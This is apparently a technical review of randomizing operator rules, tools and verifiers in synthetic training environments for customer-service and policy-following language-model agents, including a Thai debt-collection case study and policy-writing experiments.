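Shuffling helped when the model trained on one environment but made almost no difference when it trained on twelve. Romero and Karypis conclude that shuffling matters most when training environments are scarce, since having many environments already prevents a fixed link between name and content. However, the datasets differ in other ways, and the main NFCorpus comparison has only 42 usable queries. The task also involves finding information, not following rules.

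A stable identifier can be useful. Liu and colleagues give each policy a fixed one because they want the model to recall the rules without the text.

Adding and removing rules at random can produce contradictions, such as a limit of one open rental alongside a family allowance of four. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models on random combinations of writing instructions, such as a maximum number of sentences. They kept a list of conflicting pairs and never put both instructions from a pair in the same prompt. This works for short, separate instructions, but it would miss conflicts that arise only when three rules are combined.

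### One draw for the text, tools, data and verifier

When a developer changes a rule, every part of the domain that depends on it must change too. Suppose a new draw extends the shop's refund window from 30 to 60 days, and a customer asks for a refund on day 45. The correct action is now to give the refund. These are the results if one part keeps the old window:

| Part still at 30 days | What happens |
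|---|---|
| Policy text | An agent that follows the document refuses and fails |
| Refund tool | The agent correctly attempts the refund, but the tool rejects it |
| Customers' records | The other test orders are still 29 and 31 days old, so both now qualify and no longer test the deadline |
| Verifier | An agent that reads the document fails, and one that remembers 30 days passes |

An outdated verifier does the most direct harm because it rewards the habit that randomization is meant to remove. Suppose requests come on days 10, 20 and 45, the developer draws the window from the same four values as before, and the verifier wrongly applies 30 days in a share q of episodes. The 30-day rule and the drawn rule disagree on a third of requests on average. A perfect reader therefore scores 1 − q/3, while an agent that always applies 30 days scores 2/3 + q/3.

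With q at 10%, the reader scores 97% and the other agent 70%, so occasional errors reduce the advantage of reading from 33 points to 27. With q at 50%, both score 83% and reading gives no advantage. If the developer forgets to connect the verifier to the random draw, the other agent scores higher than the reader.

Randomization can also miss references in the text. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues renumber the agent's approved replies for every training example, but their audit found 56 reply numbers still written into the prose of eight procedures and two test specifications. After each reshuffle, these numbers could point to the wrong replies.

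The safest approach is to generate everything from one record of θ:

1. Draw the rule parameters and reject contradictory combinations.
2. Write the policy text from them. If a language model rewords it, check that every number and condition has survived.
3. Pass the same parameters to any tool that applies the rules.
4. Create records on both sides of each new threshold.
5. Calculate the correct outcome from s and θ, and build the verifier from that result.

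A developer can then extend the acceptance test for tasks by running the reference solution for a 60-day window against the verifier for a 30-day window. If the customer asks on day 45, the verifier should reject the solution. If it accepts the solution, either the verifier doesn't check the rule or the randomly drawn value never reached the verifier.

### The precedent in robotics

Robotics developers have randomized simulations for years, a technique called domain randomization. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The network then located real objects to within 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them among clutter. They reasoned that, with enough variety in the simulator, the model might handle the real world as one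 more variation.

A recent experiment compares fixed and randomized training directly. Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, trained controllers for a simulated four-rotor drone that balances an inverted pendulum. One controller trained on a drone with fixed properties. The other trained on a drone whose mass, inertia and motor response times changed every ten episodes, each by up to 10% in either direction. Haridevan and colleagues then tested both on 1,000 episodes with randomized properties:

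| Training | Average reward in training | Average reward under varied dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed properties | 428 | 440 |
| Randomized properties | 398 | 643 |

Randomization lowered the reward slightly during training and raised it by 46% in the test. The standard deviations in the test were large (176 and 232), but the difference is far too big to come from chance variation among 1,000 episodes. Luck in training is harder to rule out, because Haridevan and colleagues don't say how many times they trained each controller on this task. On a simpler hovering task, five training runs with different random seeds varied by only about 7%.

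This result is encouraging for rule randomization, but only as an analogy, because the two methods teach different skills:

| What varies | Does the correct action depend on it? | How can the agent find out? | What it should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures and lighting | No | It doesn't need to | Ignore the variation |
| A drone's mass and inertia | Yes | Only from how the drone moves | Cope with the whole range, or work out the value |
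| An operator's rules | Yes | From the policy document | Read the value and apply it |

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a mathematical account of randomizing textures and lighting. If the correct answer is independent of a property, training across many values of that property encourages predictions that don't depend on it. An agent that learned to ignore the refund window in this way would fail, because the correct answer depends on the window.

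The drone is a closer match, because its mass affects the correct action. But a controller can choose cautious movements that work tolerably for every mass in the range. Refunds have no such compromise, since an agent that allowed them up to day 20 at every shop would be wrong at most shops. Some controllers also have a memory, as *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes, so they can use earlier movements to estimate the mass. A customer-service agent shouldn't experiment to find the refund window, and it doesn't need to, because it can read the policy.

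### Experiments where the rules are written down

Games offer closer evidence, because researchers can put the rules in a text and change them in every episode. *RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) uses a grid game in which a document states which monsters belong to which team and which weapons defeat them. "Blessed" items might defeat poison monsters in one episode and fire monsters in the next. The agent has to find a monster from the target team, pick up the right weapon and attack. The test games use combinations of monsters, teams and weapons that did not appear in training.

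Zhong and colleagues compared a network designed to connect the goal, the document and the game board with several simpler ones. On the easiest version of the game, the simpler networks behaved much as the bound predicts:

| Network | Wins in training | Wins with held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Basic convolutional network | 24% | 25% |
| FiLM, an existing design for combining text and images | 49% | 49% |
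| Full design | 84% | 83% |

Versions of the full design with one component removed also won about 49% of games. They had often learned to use the document to attack the correct monster but picked up a weapon at random, which wins about half the time. The basic network's 24% is about what an agent would get by guessing both the weapon and the monster, although Zhong and colleagues don't say that it did.

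Randomizing the rules made reading necessary, but it didn't ensure that every network learned to read. Even the full design won only 23% of games when it trained from the start on a hard version with moving monsters, larger teams and more natural language. When Zhong and colleagues introduced these difficulties one at a time, it won 65% in training and 55% with held-out combinations. These small networks had to learn language from scratch, whereas a modern language model can already read, so the more relevant danger is that training on fixed rules makes it stop reading them.

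Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, show that this can happen. One of their tasks is a card game in which the model combines four cards to make 24. The prompt states what the jack, queen and king are worth. In the fixed condition, each is always worth 10, while in the varied condition the prompt gives different values, such as 8 for all three, or 7, 8 and 9. Lin and colleagues trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with SFT on answers alone or on answers with written reasoning.

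They also devised a direct test for non-readers. The prompt states new card values, but the scoring still uses the old ones, so only a model that ignores the prompt does well. All figures are percentages of games solved:

| Model | Training | All worth 10 | All worth 5 | All worth 7 | All worth 12 | Non-reader test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Fixed values, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
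| Llama | Varied values, answers only | 82 | 64 | 72 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama | Fixed values, with reasoning | 96 | 91 | 93 | 83 | 0 |
| Llama | Varied values, with reasoning | 97 | 93 | 93 | 90 | 0 |
| Qwen | Fixed values, answers only | 61 | 23 | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| Qwen | Varied values, answers only | 78 | 71 | 70 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen | Fixed values, with reasoning | 95 | 90 | 90 | 85 | 0 |
| Qwen | Varied values, with reasoning | 96 | 93 | 93 | 90 | 0 |

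After training on answers alone, with fixed card values, Llama treated face cards as 10 whatever value the prompt gave. Both models had mostly followed the stated values early in training but later lost that ability. Varying the values preserved the ability, and performance under the original rule also improved.

Written reasoning also preserved most of it, even with fixed values. This qualifies the argument from the bound, because an agent that could reach that score without reading may still read. Reasoning wasn't always enough, though. When Lin and colleagues renamed the four moves in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Qwen trained with reasoning and fixed names solved 73% of puzzles when the new names were letters, but only 22% when they were a mixture of letters, digits and symbols. When the names varied during training, it solved 97% and 100%, respectively.

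Lin and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its average score on these same tests, so the reported scores are somewhat inflated. Their prompts also contain only one or two short rules, while an operator's policy may be many pages long and apply over a long conversation.

A search found no controlled comparison of fixed and randomized policy text in language-model agents. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues come close. They use a varied set of procedures and test on unseen ones, but they say they have no non-randomized control, so they don't attribute their agent's improvement to randomization.

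Such a comparison would be fairly simple to set up. Two copies of a model would train on the same business, with the same number of episodes and equally difficult requests. One copy would always get the same rules, and the other would get newly randomized rules in each episode. Both would then be tested on values and types of rule that did not appear in training. Also scoring their actions by the rules from training would show whether a failing agent had ignored the document or had read it and made a mistake.

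### How randomization can fail

An agent may learn the range of values instead of learning to read them. If it trains on windows of 7, 14, 30 and 60 days, it could learn four separate responses and have no good response to a 21-day window. Pyatkin and colleagues tested a similar problem using writing instructions that contain a number. In one condition, the model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and was tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on a range separate from the test range consistently did worse than models trained on the test range itself. Models trained on a wider range that included the test range did about as well as the latter, and often better.

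The card game shows that a model can read a rule correctly and still fail when the values are outside the training range. Without written reasoning, the models with varied training solved about 70% of games when face cards were worth 7, but only about 10% when they were worth 12. No card had counted for more than 10 in training, and the same models solved only 3% to 4% of games with ordinary cards numbered 14 to 19, so they probably struggled with the arithmetic. Training with written reasoning raised the success rate to 90% when face cards were worth 12. Similarly, an agent might find an unusually large fee in the policy and then miscalculate the total.

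An agent may also learn one template. If every training document contains the sentence "Customers may return items within N days", the agent only has to find N. It may then mishandle a shop that accepts returns only for faulty goods. IFEval, a popular test of precise instruction following, uses 25 templates with changing details, and many models do well on it. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 new kinds of instruction, and then-leading models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed them less than half the time. Training on a wider variety of instructions improved results on the new kinds.

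They also removed whole categories of instruction from training. Leaving out instructions about letter case or format barely affected the IFEval score, while leaving out those about length or keywords lowered it most. A model can therefore learn some kinds of rule from related ones, but others need direct practice. A developer who tests only on new refund windows will not find out which kinds of operator rule need that practice.

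No operator writes down every rule, so agents need sensible defaults for the rest. The last danger is that training which constantly replaces ordinary rules with arbitrary ones may lead an agent to treat anything unwritten as allowed, or as forbidden. There seems to be no direct test of this in agents with policy documents. The nearest evidence again comes from Pyatkin and colleagues, whose training made models favour the instruction over the task itself. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, a model trained this way tends to obey the restriction at the expense of the recipe. One 8-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval rose from 81.1 to 92.2, while its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a reward for overall quality to balance the instruction against the task.

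Removing rules at random raises the same question for the verifier. If the bicycle firm's document no longer limits fee waivers, should the agent waive every fee that a customer complains about, or none? The developer has to choose an answer and give the agent some way to know it, such as a general sentence about cases that the document doesn't cover, so that the agent's score doesn't depend on a guess.

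Some rules shouldn't vary. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests prescriptions. Nobody could shuffle the links between symptoms and drugs just to make the system consult each patient's history. In customer service, an agent should check a caller's identity before revealing an account balance, whichever business it works for. If some training documents omitted that step and the verifier rewarded the agent for skipping it, the agent would learn that the check is optional. Developers can randomize the rules on which real operators differ and keep the others constant. An agent that memorizes the constant rules will still act correctly when a policy document omits them.

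## A test on procedures the agent had never seen

In their October 2026 debt-collection study, Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues trained a small model on hundreds of randomized procedures and tested it on one whose entire lineage they had withheld from training. A lineage is a base procedure and all its generated variants. If they had withheld only single variants, the model could have trained on near-copies of the test procedure that differed in little more than tool names.

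### Calls that have to follow the law

The agent phones people in Thailand who owe money, and the law limits what it may say. According to the Office of the Council of State's unofficial English translation of the *Debt Collection Act, B.E. 2558 (2015)*, a collector who reaches anyone other than the debtor or a person the debtor has nominated may ask only where to find either of them. The collector may not mention the debt unless the person is the debtor's spouse, parent or descendant and asks why the collector is calling. An outside agency that collects for a creditor must state its own name, the creditor's name and the amount owed.

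The agent therefore has to find out who has answered before it mentions money. Each creditor adds its own rules, such as how often the agent may ask for payment and which disposition it must record. A disposition is a code for how the call ended, such as with a promise to pay.

Creditors keep the personal data from these calls on their own premises, where the agent has to run on a single 40 GB accelerator and respond within about a second. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues therefore chose Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters.

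The agent speaks only by choosing numbered sentences from a catalogue that the creditor has approved, and the environment fills in details such as the amount. Lawyers can review every sentence in advance, but the agent can still choose one at the wrong moment, for example by stating the balance to the debtor's neighbour.

### One specification with four uses

Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues describe each creditor's procedure in a machine-readable file called a FlowSpec. A representative file has 15 states, 7 tools, 15 customer events, 35 constraints, 16 routes for common questions and 57 approved sentences. Each state is a stage of the call and lists the sentences the agent may use, the tools it must call on entering the state, and the next state for each thing the caller might do.

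One file, for example, declares a tool named `check_account_status`. The agent may call it only after the caller has confirmed their name, must call it before disclosing the balance, and may call it only once. Programs use this declaration in four ways:

| Use | What the programs produce | For `check_account_status` |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A description of the states and rules, with the catalogue | Tells the agent when to check the account |
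| Environment | Tool schemas and conditions for using each tool | Blocks the check until the caller confirms their name |
| Training examples | The correct tool calls and replies for a given caller | Confirms the name, then checks the account |
| Tests | The expected tools, sentences and disposition | Fails an agent that skips the check |

This prevents the mismatches that arise when one part of a domain keeps an old rule. But a program can check only 8 of the representative file's 35 constraints. The agent reads the other 27 as ordinary text, and nothing tests whether it obeys them.

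To generate the training conversations, a program called a walker follows the states and works out which tool calls the agent must make and which sentences are acceptable. No language model writes the agent's side. Another program chooses what the caller does, favouring branches with few examples so far. A real backend processes the tool calls, and a further check removes conversations that break a constraint.

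### 340 procedures from eight lineages

The eight base procedures cover four debt collectors and four other kinds of outbound call: appointment reminders, delivery notifications, surveys and entertainment. All the data are synthetic. A program generated 340 variants by changing nine features, which Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues call levers:

| Lever | How it varies |
|---|---|
| Tool names | Drawn from a list of names for the tool's role |
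| Argument names | Redrawn, then mapped back to the original arguments |
| Identity check comes first | Probability 0.4 |
| Limit on payment requests | Drawn from 1, 2, 2 and 3 |
| Condition on reading the account | Probability 0.35 |
| Callback branch removed | Probability 0.3 |
| Common questions | 0 to 4 optional ones removed |
| Extra phrasings | Always added, for 25–60% of the things the agent may need to say and at least four of them |
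| Extra general-purpose tool | Probability 0.35 |

The limit on payment requests is two in half the draws, so an agent that always assumed two would be right half the time. The identity lever needs care because Thai law protects the debtor's privacy under every procedure. Variants without an early identity check must still require the agent to verify the caller before disclosing the debt.

The variants differ more in their names than in their structure. The overlap between a variant's tool names and those of its base procedure averages only 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 85 of the 340 variants have a different number of states, and 86 have a different number of transitions between states. However, 274 have a different number of routes for common questions.

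A program also renumbers and reorders the approved sentences for every conversation. The states refer to sentences by meaning, so the numbers can change without altering the procedure.

Withholding one lineage left 297 procedures for training, which yielded 2,637 conversations. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues used 2,506 of these for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the rest for validation. They trained with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. Training took about five hours on one H100 processor.

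### Checks on the procedure and checks on the conversation

The test has 43 scenarios, each with a fixed script for the caller, and covers four procedures that were absent from training. Three of the procedures, used in 22 scenarios, belong to lineages with other variants in training. The fourth, used in the other 21, is a debt-collection procedure from the withheld lineage. Training still included the lineages of three other debt collectors, so these 21 scenarios test how the agent handles a new creditor, not a new kind of business.

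Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues distinguish documented checks, where the procedure determines the right answer, such as which tools the agent must call and which disposition it must record, from grounded checks, where the conversation determines it. If a caller promises to pay on Friday, a grounded check tests whether the agent entered Friday as the date, and a documented check tests whether it chose the creditor's code for a promise to pay.

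| Measure | Related lineages, before training | Related lineages, after | Withheld lineage, before training | Withheld lineage, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required tools called | 42/53 | 53/53 | 45/63 | 60/63 |
| Correct disposition | 11/22 | 22/22 | 11/21 | 18/21 |
| **All documented checks** | 53/75 (71%) | 75/75 (100%) | 56/84 (67%) | 78/84 (93%) |
| Arguments correct | 44/44 | 59/59 | 46/46 | 61/61 |
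| Sentences allowed on this path | 79/83 | 86/86 | 71/71 | 71/71 |
| **All grounded checks** | 123/127 (97%) | 145/145 (100%) | 117/117 (100%) | 132/132 (100%) |
| Required statements made | 79/86 | 86/86 | 67/71 | 71/71 |
| Checkable constraints obeyed | 95/96 | 96/96 | 125/126 | 126/126 |
| **Scenarios passed** | 7/22 | 22/22 | 8/21 | 18/21 |

A scenario counts as passed only if the agent passes every check in it. Overall, the number passed rose from 15 to 40 out of 43. The three remaining failures were all on the withheld lineage, in the three scenarios where the agent didn't record the correct disposition. Its three missing tool calls must also have come from those scenarios, because a missing call anywhere else would have caused another failure.

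The untrained model's main weakness was omitting required steps. It never made the required statements in the wrong order, although the order of the call is the study's main legal concern. It also obeyed almost all the checkable constraints, so better obedience to limits on payment requests can explain little of the improvement.

The perfect grounded scores should be read with some caution. The argument check covers only the calls an agent makes. On the withheld lineage, the untrained model made 46 calls and the trained model made 61. An agent that skips a required call loses a documented mark but not a grounded one. The sentence check is also lenient, because it accepts a sentence that belongs anywhere on the call's path, even if the agent used it at the wrong turn.

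Both versions attempted the same scenarios, so Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues compared the results in pairs with an exact McNemar test, which considers only the scenarios where the two results differ. On the withheld lineage, ten scenarios went from fail to pass and none went from pass to fail. If training made no difference, each change would be equally likely in either direction, and the chance of all ten going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. On the related lineages, 15 scenarios improved and none got worse (p = 6.1 × 10⁻⁵). For all 43 scenarios together, p is 6.0 × 10⁻⁸.

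The improvement is also much larger than the variation between runs. With sampling turned off, the same model and prompt still scored 8/21 in one run and 9/21 in another.

### What might explain the improvement

The training clearly helped, but the study had no non-randomized control, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from randomization. A model trained on the same number of conversations from the seven unmodified base procedures might have learned habits that suit every FlowSpec file, such as recording a disposition before ending the call. Those habits would work on the withheld lineage too. Lin and colleagues did compare fixed and varied instructions, but only in simple games.

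The paired tests also can't show that the result would hold for other lineages. All 21 scenarios from the withheld lineage share one procedure, so a small p-value shows only that the model improved on that procedure. The model might still fail on a procedure with an unusual structure. Testing more lineages would be much stronger evidence than adding scenarios to this one.

The scripted callers made the test easier than real calls would be. Their behaviour came from the events listed in the procedure, so no caller did anything the procedure didn't cover. The test also used text, so there were no speech recognition errors. Five scenarios named a tool that the agent must not call, and neither version called it, but a persistent caller might have made that mistake more likely.

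Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues also did not test revised versions of procedures from training. If a creditor cuts its limit on payment requests from three to one, the agent has to give up a familiar rule, which may be harder than following an unfamiliar procedure. Liu and colleagues' model, which had learned one policy without its text in the prompt, did badly when the rules changed. A direct test would change one rule in a training procedure and rerun the scenarios that rule affects.

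A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, passed 37 of the 43 scenarios without any of this training, three fewer than the trained 9B model. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues don't give a paired test for this comparison, but a difference of three scenarios is too small to show that either model is better. Even if the 9B model had passed everything the larger one passed plus three more, a paired test would give p = 0.25.

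The larger model doesn't fit on the clients' hardware at 16 bits per parameter because its weights alone take about 54 GB. At 8 bits they would take about 27 GB, but the study didn't test a compressed version. The training is therefore most useful to creditors who need a small model. For an operator with more hardware, a larger model might follow new procedures well enough without the training.

### Errors that the training and the test share

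Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues also audited the specifications and the material generated from them. They found 11 defects, of which the test scores exposed eight. The table shows three of those eight and all three hidden ones:

| Defect | Extent | Exposed by the scores? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent told an unverified caller the balance | About 1% of generated episodes | Yes |
| A repair example contained an amount the caller never stated | 15% of episodes | Yes |
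| The test required a disposition tool that the procedure didn't have | One deployment | Yes |
| The procedure treated silence as a successful call | 3 procedures | No |
| The procedure used data fields as scratch space | 3 procedures | No |
| The generator wrote its internal data into a customer-facing field | 441 of 970 recorded calls | No |

Disclosing balances is the kind of act that Thai law prohibits. At a rate of 1%, the 2,506 training conversations would include about 25 examples. The defect probably showed up in the scores because the faulty episodes conflicted with the specification, which required an identity check.

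The silence defect was in the specification itself. If a caller says nothing, the procedure gives the call a successful disposition, and the training examples demonstrate this. The test gives full marks for recording a success and fails an agent that more sensibly records no contact. More training would only make the agent more likely to repeat the mistake.

Using one source for the instructions, training examples and tests keeps them consistent but doesn't make them correct. If different people had written the rules and the tests, they might have disagreed about silence, and someone could have investigated. A single source therefore needs some independent checks. A lawyer could write a few test calls directly from the statute without looking at the specification. If a file allowed disclosure to any relative, a test call with the debtor's brother would reveal the error, because the law's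 exception doesn't cover siblings.

Faulty scoring software can hide errors too. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found that τ-bench's scoring function replays the correct actions on the database and doesn't restore it afterward. This doesn't affect τ-bench's own program, which uses the score the function returns. But Chen's program scored the episodes separately after they ended, when the database already contained the correct solution, and reported a success rate of 94.3% over 4,320 episodes. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database, the rate fell to 65.5% and a different agent ranked first.

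Chen recommends testing the scorer on known cases, as the acceptance test does for tasks. These tests would catch the database fault but not the silence defect, because the reference solution for a silent caller contains the same mistake.

A policy document can also fail to express what its operator wants. *PolicyBank* (2026) describes a policy that offers compensation for delays only to customers who ask to change their booking. An agent that follows the text refuses customers who only report a delay, although the operator meant to compensate everyone affected. PolicyBank refines the agent's interpretation of the policy using past episodes and feedback from developers, who know what the operator intended.

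### Writing an organization's rules

In FlowSpec, people write the base procedures and a model learns to follow them. *RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) instead trained models to write the rules. The model receives a requirement in plain English and a schema of the organization's people, records and actions. It writes policies in Cedar, a language for access control, to determine who may do what. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does.

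Under one requirement, finance managers can make payments only during business hours, and the invoice must be approved unless the manager is on the corporate network. A model might write one permit rule for approved invoices and another for the corporate network. If the second rule leaves out the business-hours condition, a manager on the corporate network can issue payments at midnight.

Zhou and colleagues test the code with three kinds of check. Let P be the set of requests that the code allows, R a reference set and D the requests that the check covers:

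| Check | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | P ∩ D ⊆ R | The code allows no payments outside business hours |
| Floor | R ∩ D ⊆ P | Managers can pay approved invoices during business hours |
| Liveness | P ∩ R ∩ D ≠ ∅ | At least one legitimate payment remains possible |

A solver determines whether each condition holds for all possible requests, not just a sample. When a ceiling or floor check fails, the solver can often produce a request that the code handles wrongly.

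SFT on 4,386 verified examples raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 2.67% to 42.93% on 375 held-out requirements from the same 44 domains. Much of this improvement came from learning to write valid Cedar, which made up 45% of the model's answers before training and 99% afterwards. GPT-6 Astra scored 33.60% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.67% without training on these examples. The comparison favours the trained model because one pipeline generated both the training data and the tests. As in FlowSpec, the model may have learned how that pipeline resolved ambiguous requirements.

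Ordinary RL then added only half a point. In 39% of groups every attempt failed, which left the model with nothing to learn from. RAISE-OC, the most successful of the six RL methods, gives the model hints in these cases. It takes up to four of the most common failed checks and puts each in a separate prompt, with a wrongly handled request if the solver found one. The model tries again, but training updates it as if it had received only the original requirement.

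To do this, training multiplies the signal from each token (a word or piece of a word) by a ratio:

ρ = P(token | requirement) / P(token | requirement and hint).

A token that the model would rarely produce without the hint gets little credit. RAISE-OC raised the success rate to 46.93%, a gain of 15 requirements out of 375. Each method had only one training run, so part of the difference could be luck.

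The same model's score on CedarBench, a separate set of 221 scenarios, also rose from 39.37% after SFT to 43.44% after RAISE-OC. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers also helped build CedarBench, so it does not come from an independent team.

### One organization with changing rules

Zhou and colleagues then fixed the schema and six actions of one synthetic organization and varied its rules from case to case, much like rule randomization within one domain. The SFT model that had scored 42.93% across the 44 domains solved only 20 of these 256 cases (7.81%). The researchers conclude that one organization's rules can differ substantially from the multi-domain data. The cases may also be harder, because about 86% of the multi-domain scenarios set rules for only one action, and a case with rules for several actions gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

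Adding the verification plan to the prompt raised the score to 58.20%. The plan breaks the requirement into separate properties, so much of the difficulty was apparently in working out what the rules implied.

One further pass of training on 1,024 of the organization's cases raised the success rate without the plan from 7.81% to 94.92% (243 of 256). During this training, a version of the model that could see the verified solution guided the model's own attempts. The test cases combined rules in new ways, but individual rules had appeared in training. The result shows that a model can recombine familiar rules very well. It doesn't show that the model can handle a new kind of rule, and the reported results don't show whether the specialized model could still write rules for other organizations.

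Following rules requires different skills from writing them. A model that writes access-control policies produces code once, and a solver can check it before anyone uses it. A customer-service agent has to apply its policy document afresh in every conversation, while collecting facts and dealing with a customer who may want an exception. A verifier usually checks only that conversation. Errors also have different consequences, because a faulty access rule affects every matching request and a sensible agent can't correct it.

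Cedar can cover only part of an operator's policy. It can block a payment, but it can't make an agent explain a refusal or wait for a customer's agreement. Zhou and colleagues also exclude requirements that depend on past actions the system hasn't stored.

Zhou and colleagues' results are most relevant to pipelines such as AgentSkiller, where a language model translates a policy document into tool code. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for almost 98% of requirements but satisfied every check for only about a third, so code that runs may still apply the wrong rule. Detailed error messages can help. The 9B SFT model's success rate rose from 42.93% to 64.00% when it was shown its failed checks and the available counterexamples, but only to 45.33% when it was told just that it had failed.

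## How diverse the generated collections are

The debt-collection agent trained on 297 procedures that were derived from seven base files. Other collections are far larger, but their sizes are hard to compare because each pipeline's output is counted in a different unit.

One of them, *ASTRA* (2026), comes from the research group Beike Language and Intelligence and starts from existing tools. The group collected tool documentation from public listings, internal files and earlier datasets, and sorted it by the service that offers each tool. It calls each set of tools a server, a term from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. It dropped tools with vague descriptions and servers with fewer than three tools. Some of the remaining servers actually run, while a language model simulates the others from their documentation.

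| Collection | Reported number | What each one is | Tools and tasks | Operator's written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentScaler | Over 1,000 domains | A group of related programming interfaces with a database | Over 30,000 tools | Not part of the tool documents |
| EnvScaler | 191 environments | A business inferred from an existing task | About 3,550 tools (18.6 each), about 7,000 scenarios | 4.6 rules each on average |
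| Agent World Model | 1,000 environments | An app or website with a database | 35,062 tools, 10,000 tasks | None described |
| SynthTools | 6,800 environments | A set of simulated tools for one kind of task | 73,883 tools, 79,925 tasks | None, though tool descriptions limit the arguments |
| AgentMercury | 4,783 environments | A company with several software services | Ten shared tools, plus four for each further kind of record | Rules across services, which the agent can find in company documents |
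| AgentSkiller | 300 topics | A label such as `dental_services` | 11,522 episodes | One policy document per service |
| *ASTRA* | 1,585 servers in 41 fields | The tools that one service offers | 19,036 tools | Not part of the tool documents |

In SynthTools, an environment is a set of roughly 10 to 14 tools developed from one kind of task, such as checking product descriptions, so a whole business would need many environments. Castellani and colleagues claim more than twice as many domains as earlier collections and more than twice as many tools per domain, but no single meaning of "domain" makes both claims true when SynthTools is compared with Agent World Model. If a domain is an environment, SynthTools has 6,800 domains and Agent World Model has 1,000, but a SynthTools domain contains only about 11 tools, compared with 35 in Agent World Model. If a domain is one of SynthTools' 100 broad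 fields, such as finance, each contains about 740 tools, but SynthTools then has far fewer domains than Agent World Model. Only the total number of tools has clearly doubled.

For RL, *ASTRA* uses "environment" for something even smaller. Its pipeline breaks a question into sub-questions and writes a short Python tool for each sub-question that a later step depends on. A tool passes its test if its output contains the known answer. Each question gets its own environment, so the number of environments equals the number of tasks, and none of them models a business with rules.

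### Why the counts overstate variety

Domains from one pipeline resemble each other because the same model writes them from the same prompts. Some of the resemblance is deliberate. In AgentSkiller, every tool requires all its arguments, and a planned sequence of calls typically starts by authorizing the user. Every kind of record must have columns for physical details, dates, current status and location. Sun and colleagues impose this structure so that the parts fit together, but an agent that learns the routine in one domain can repeat it in all the others.

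Variants of one base domain add even less. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when people from the same household give similar answers. Suppose a collection has n domains in groups of m variants, and ρ is the correlation between an agent's results on two variants from the same group. For estimating the agent's average performance, the collection is worth about

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

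independent domains. A thousand domains made from 100 bases, with ten variants each, would be worth 526 independent domains if ρ were 0.1, and 182 if it were 0.5. For the debt-collection study's 340 variants of eight lineages, a ρ of 0.5 would give about 16. The formula describes how well a collection measures an agent, not how much the agent learns from it, and a developer would have to estimate ρ from test results.

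The counts also include tasks that no agent can complete. Wang and colleagues had two language models look for bugs in samples from Agent World Model and EnvScaler. GPT-5.1 flagged 14.0% of Agent World Model's tasks and 57.1% of EnvScaler's as blocked by bugs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 11.5% and 46.8%. If those rates hold across the full collection, only 3,000 to 3,700 of EnvScaler's 7,000 scenarios are usable. The comparison needs some caution, because Wang and colleagues built one of the two collections and no person checked all the verdicts.

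Wang and colleagues trained agents on only 526 of their 1,000 domains because of computing costs. Qwen3-8B never solved 23.7% of the training tasks, so it probably learned little from them.

### Measures of variety

No single number captures how much two domains differ. These five measures cover different parts of the problem:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it captures | What it misses |
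|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | Turn two descriptions into vectors and subtract their cosine similarity from 1 | Differences in topic and wording | A new limit or fee, which barely changes the text |
| Overlap of tool names | Divide the number of names that both domains use by the number that either uses (the Jaccard index) | Copied vocabulary | Identical tools with different names |
| Structure of tool dependencies | Draw an arrow from each tool to the tools that need its output, then compare the graphs without names | Different workflows | Who may do what, and when |
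| Number of distinct rule types | Sort rules into types, such as deadlines, quotas and required steps, and count the types | The range of rules an agent must apply | Values, exceptions and how rules combine |
| Disagreement between rulebooks | Apply two rulebooks to the same situations and count how often the correct action differs | Whether an agent can reuse remembered rules | Anything outside the chosen situations |

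Suppose a collection already contains the bicycle-rental firm, whose tools are `find_bikes`, `get_customer`, `start_rental`, `end_rental` and `waive_fee`. A developer adds a music studio that rents out practice rooms, with the tools `search_rooms`, `view_member`, `open_session`, `close_session` and `cancel_charge`. The vocabulary is new, but the rules are the same:

| Bicycle firm | Music studio |
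|---|---|
| A customer may have one open rental | A member may have one open session |
| Plus members get 10% off rentals longer than four hours | Gold members get 10% off sessions longer than four hours |
| The agent may waive one late fee per customer per year | The agent may cancel one overrun charge per member per year |

The developer also adds a second bicycle firm with the same database and tools as the first. The second firm allows two open rentals, gives no discounts and never waives a fee. Four situations are enough to compare the rulebooks: a customer with one open rental asks for another, a plus member returns a bike after five hours, a customer asks for a first waiver, and a non-member returns a bike after two hours.

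| Compared with the first bicycle firm | Music studio | Second bicycle firm |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of tool names | 0% | 100% |
| Embedding distance | Probably large | Probably small |
| Structure of tool dependencies | Same | Same |
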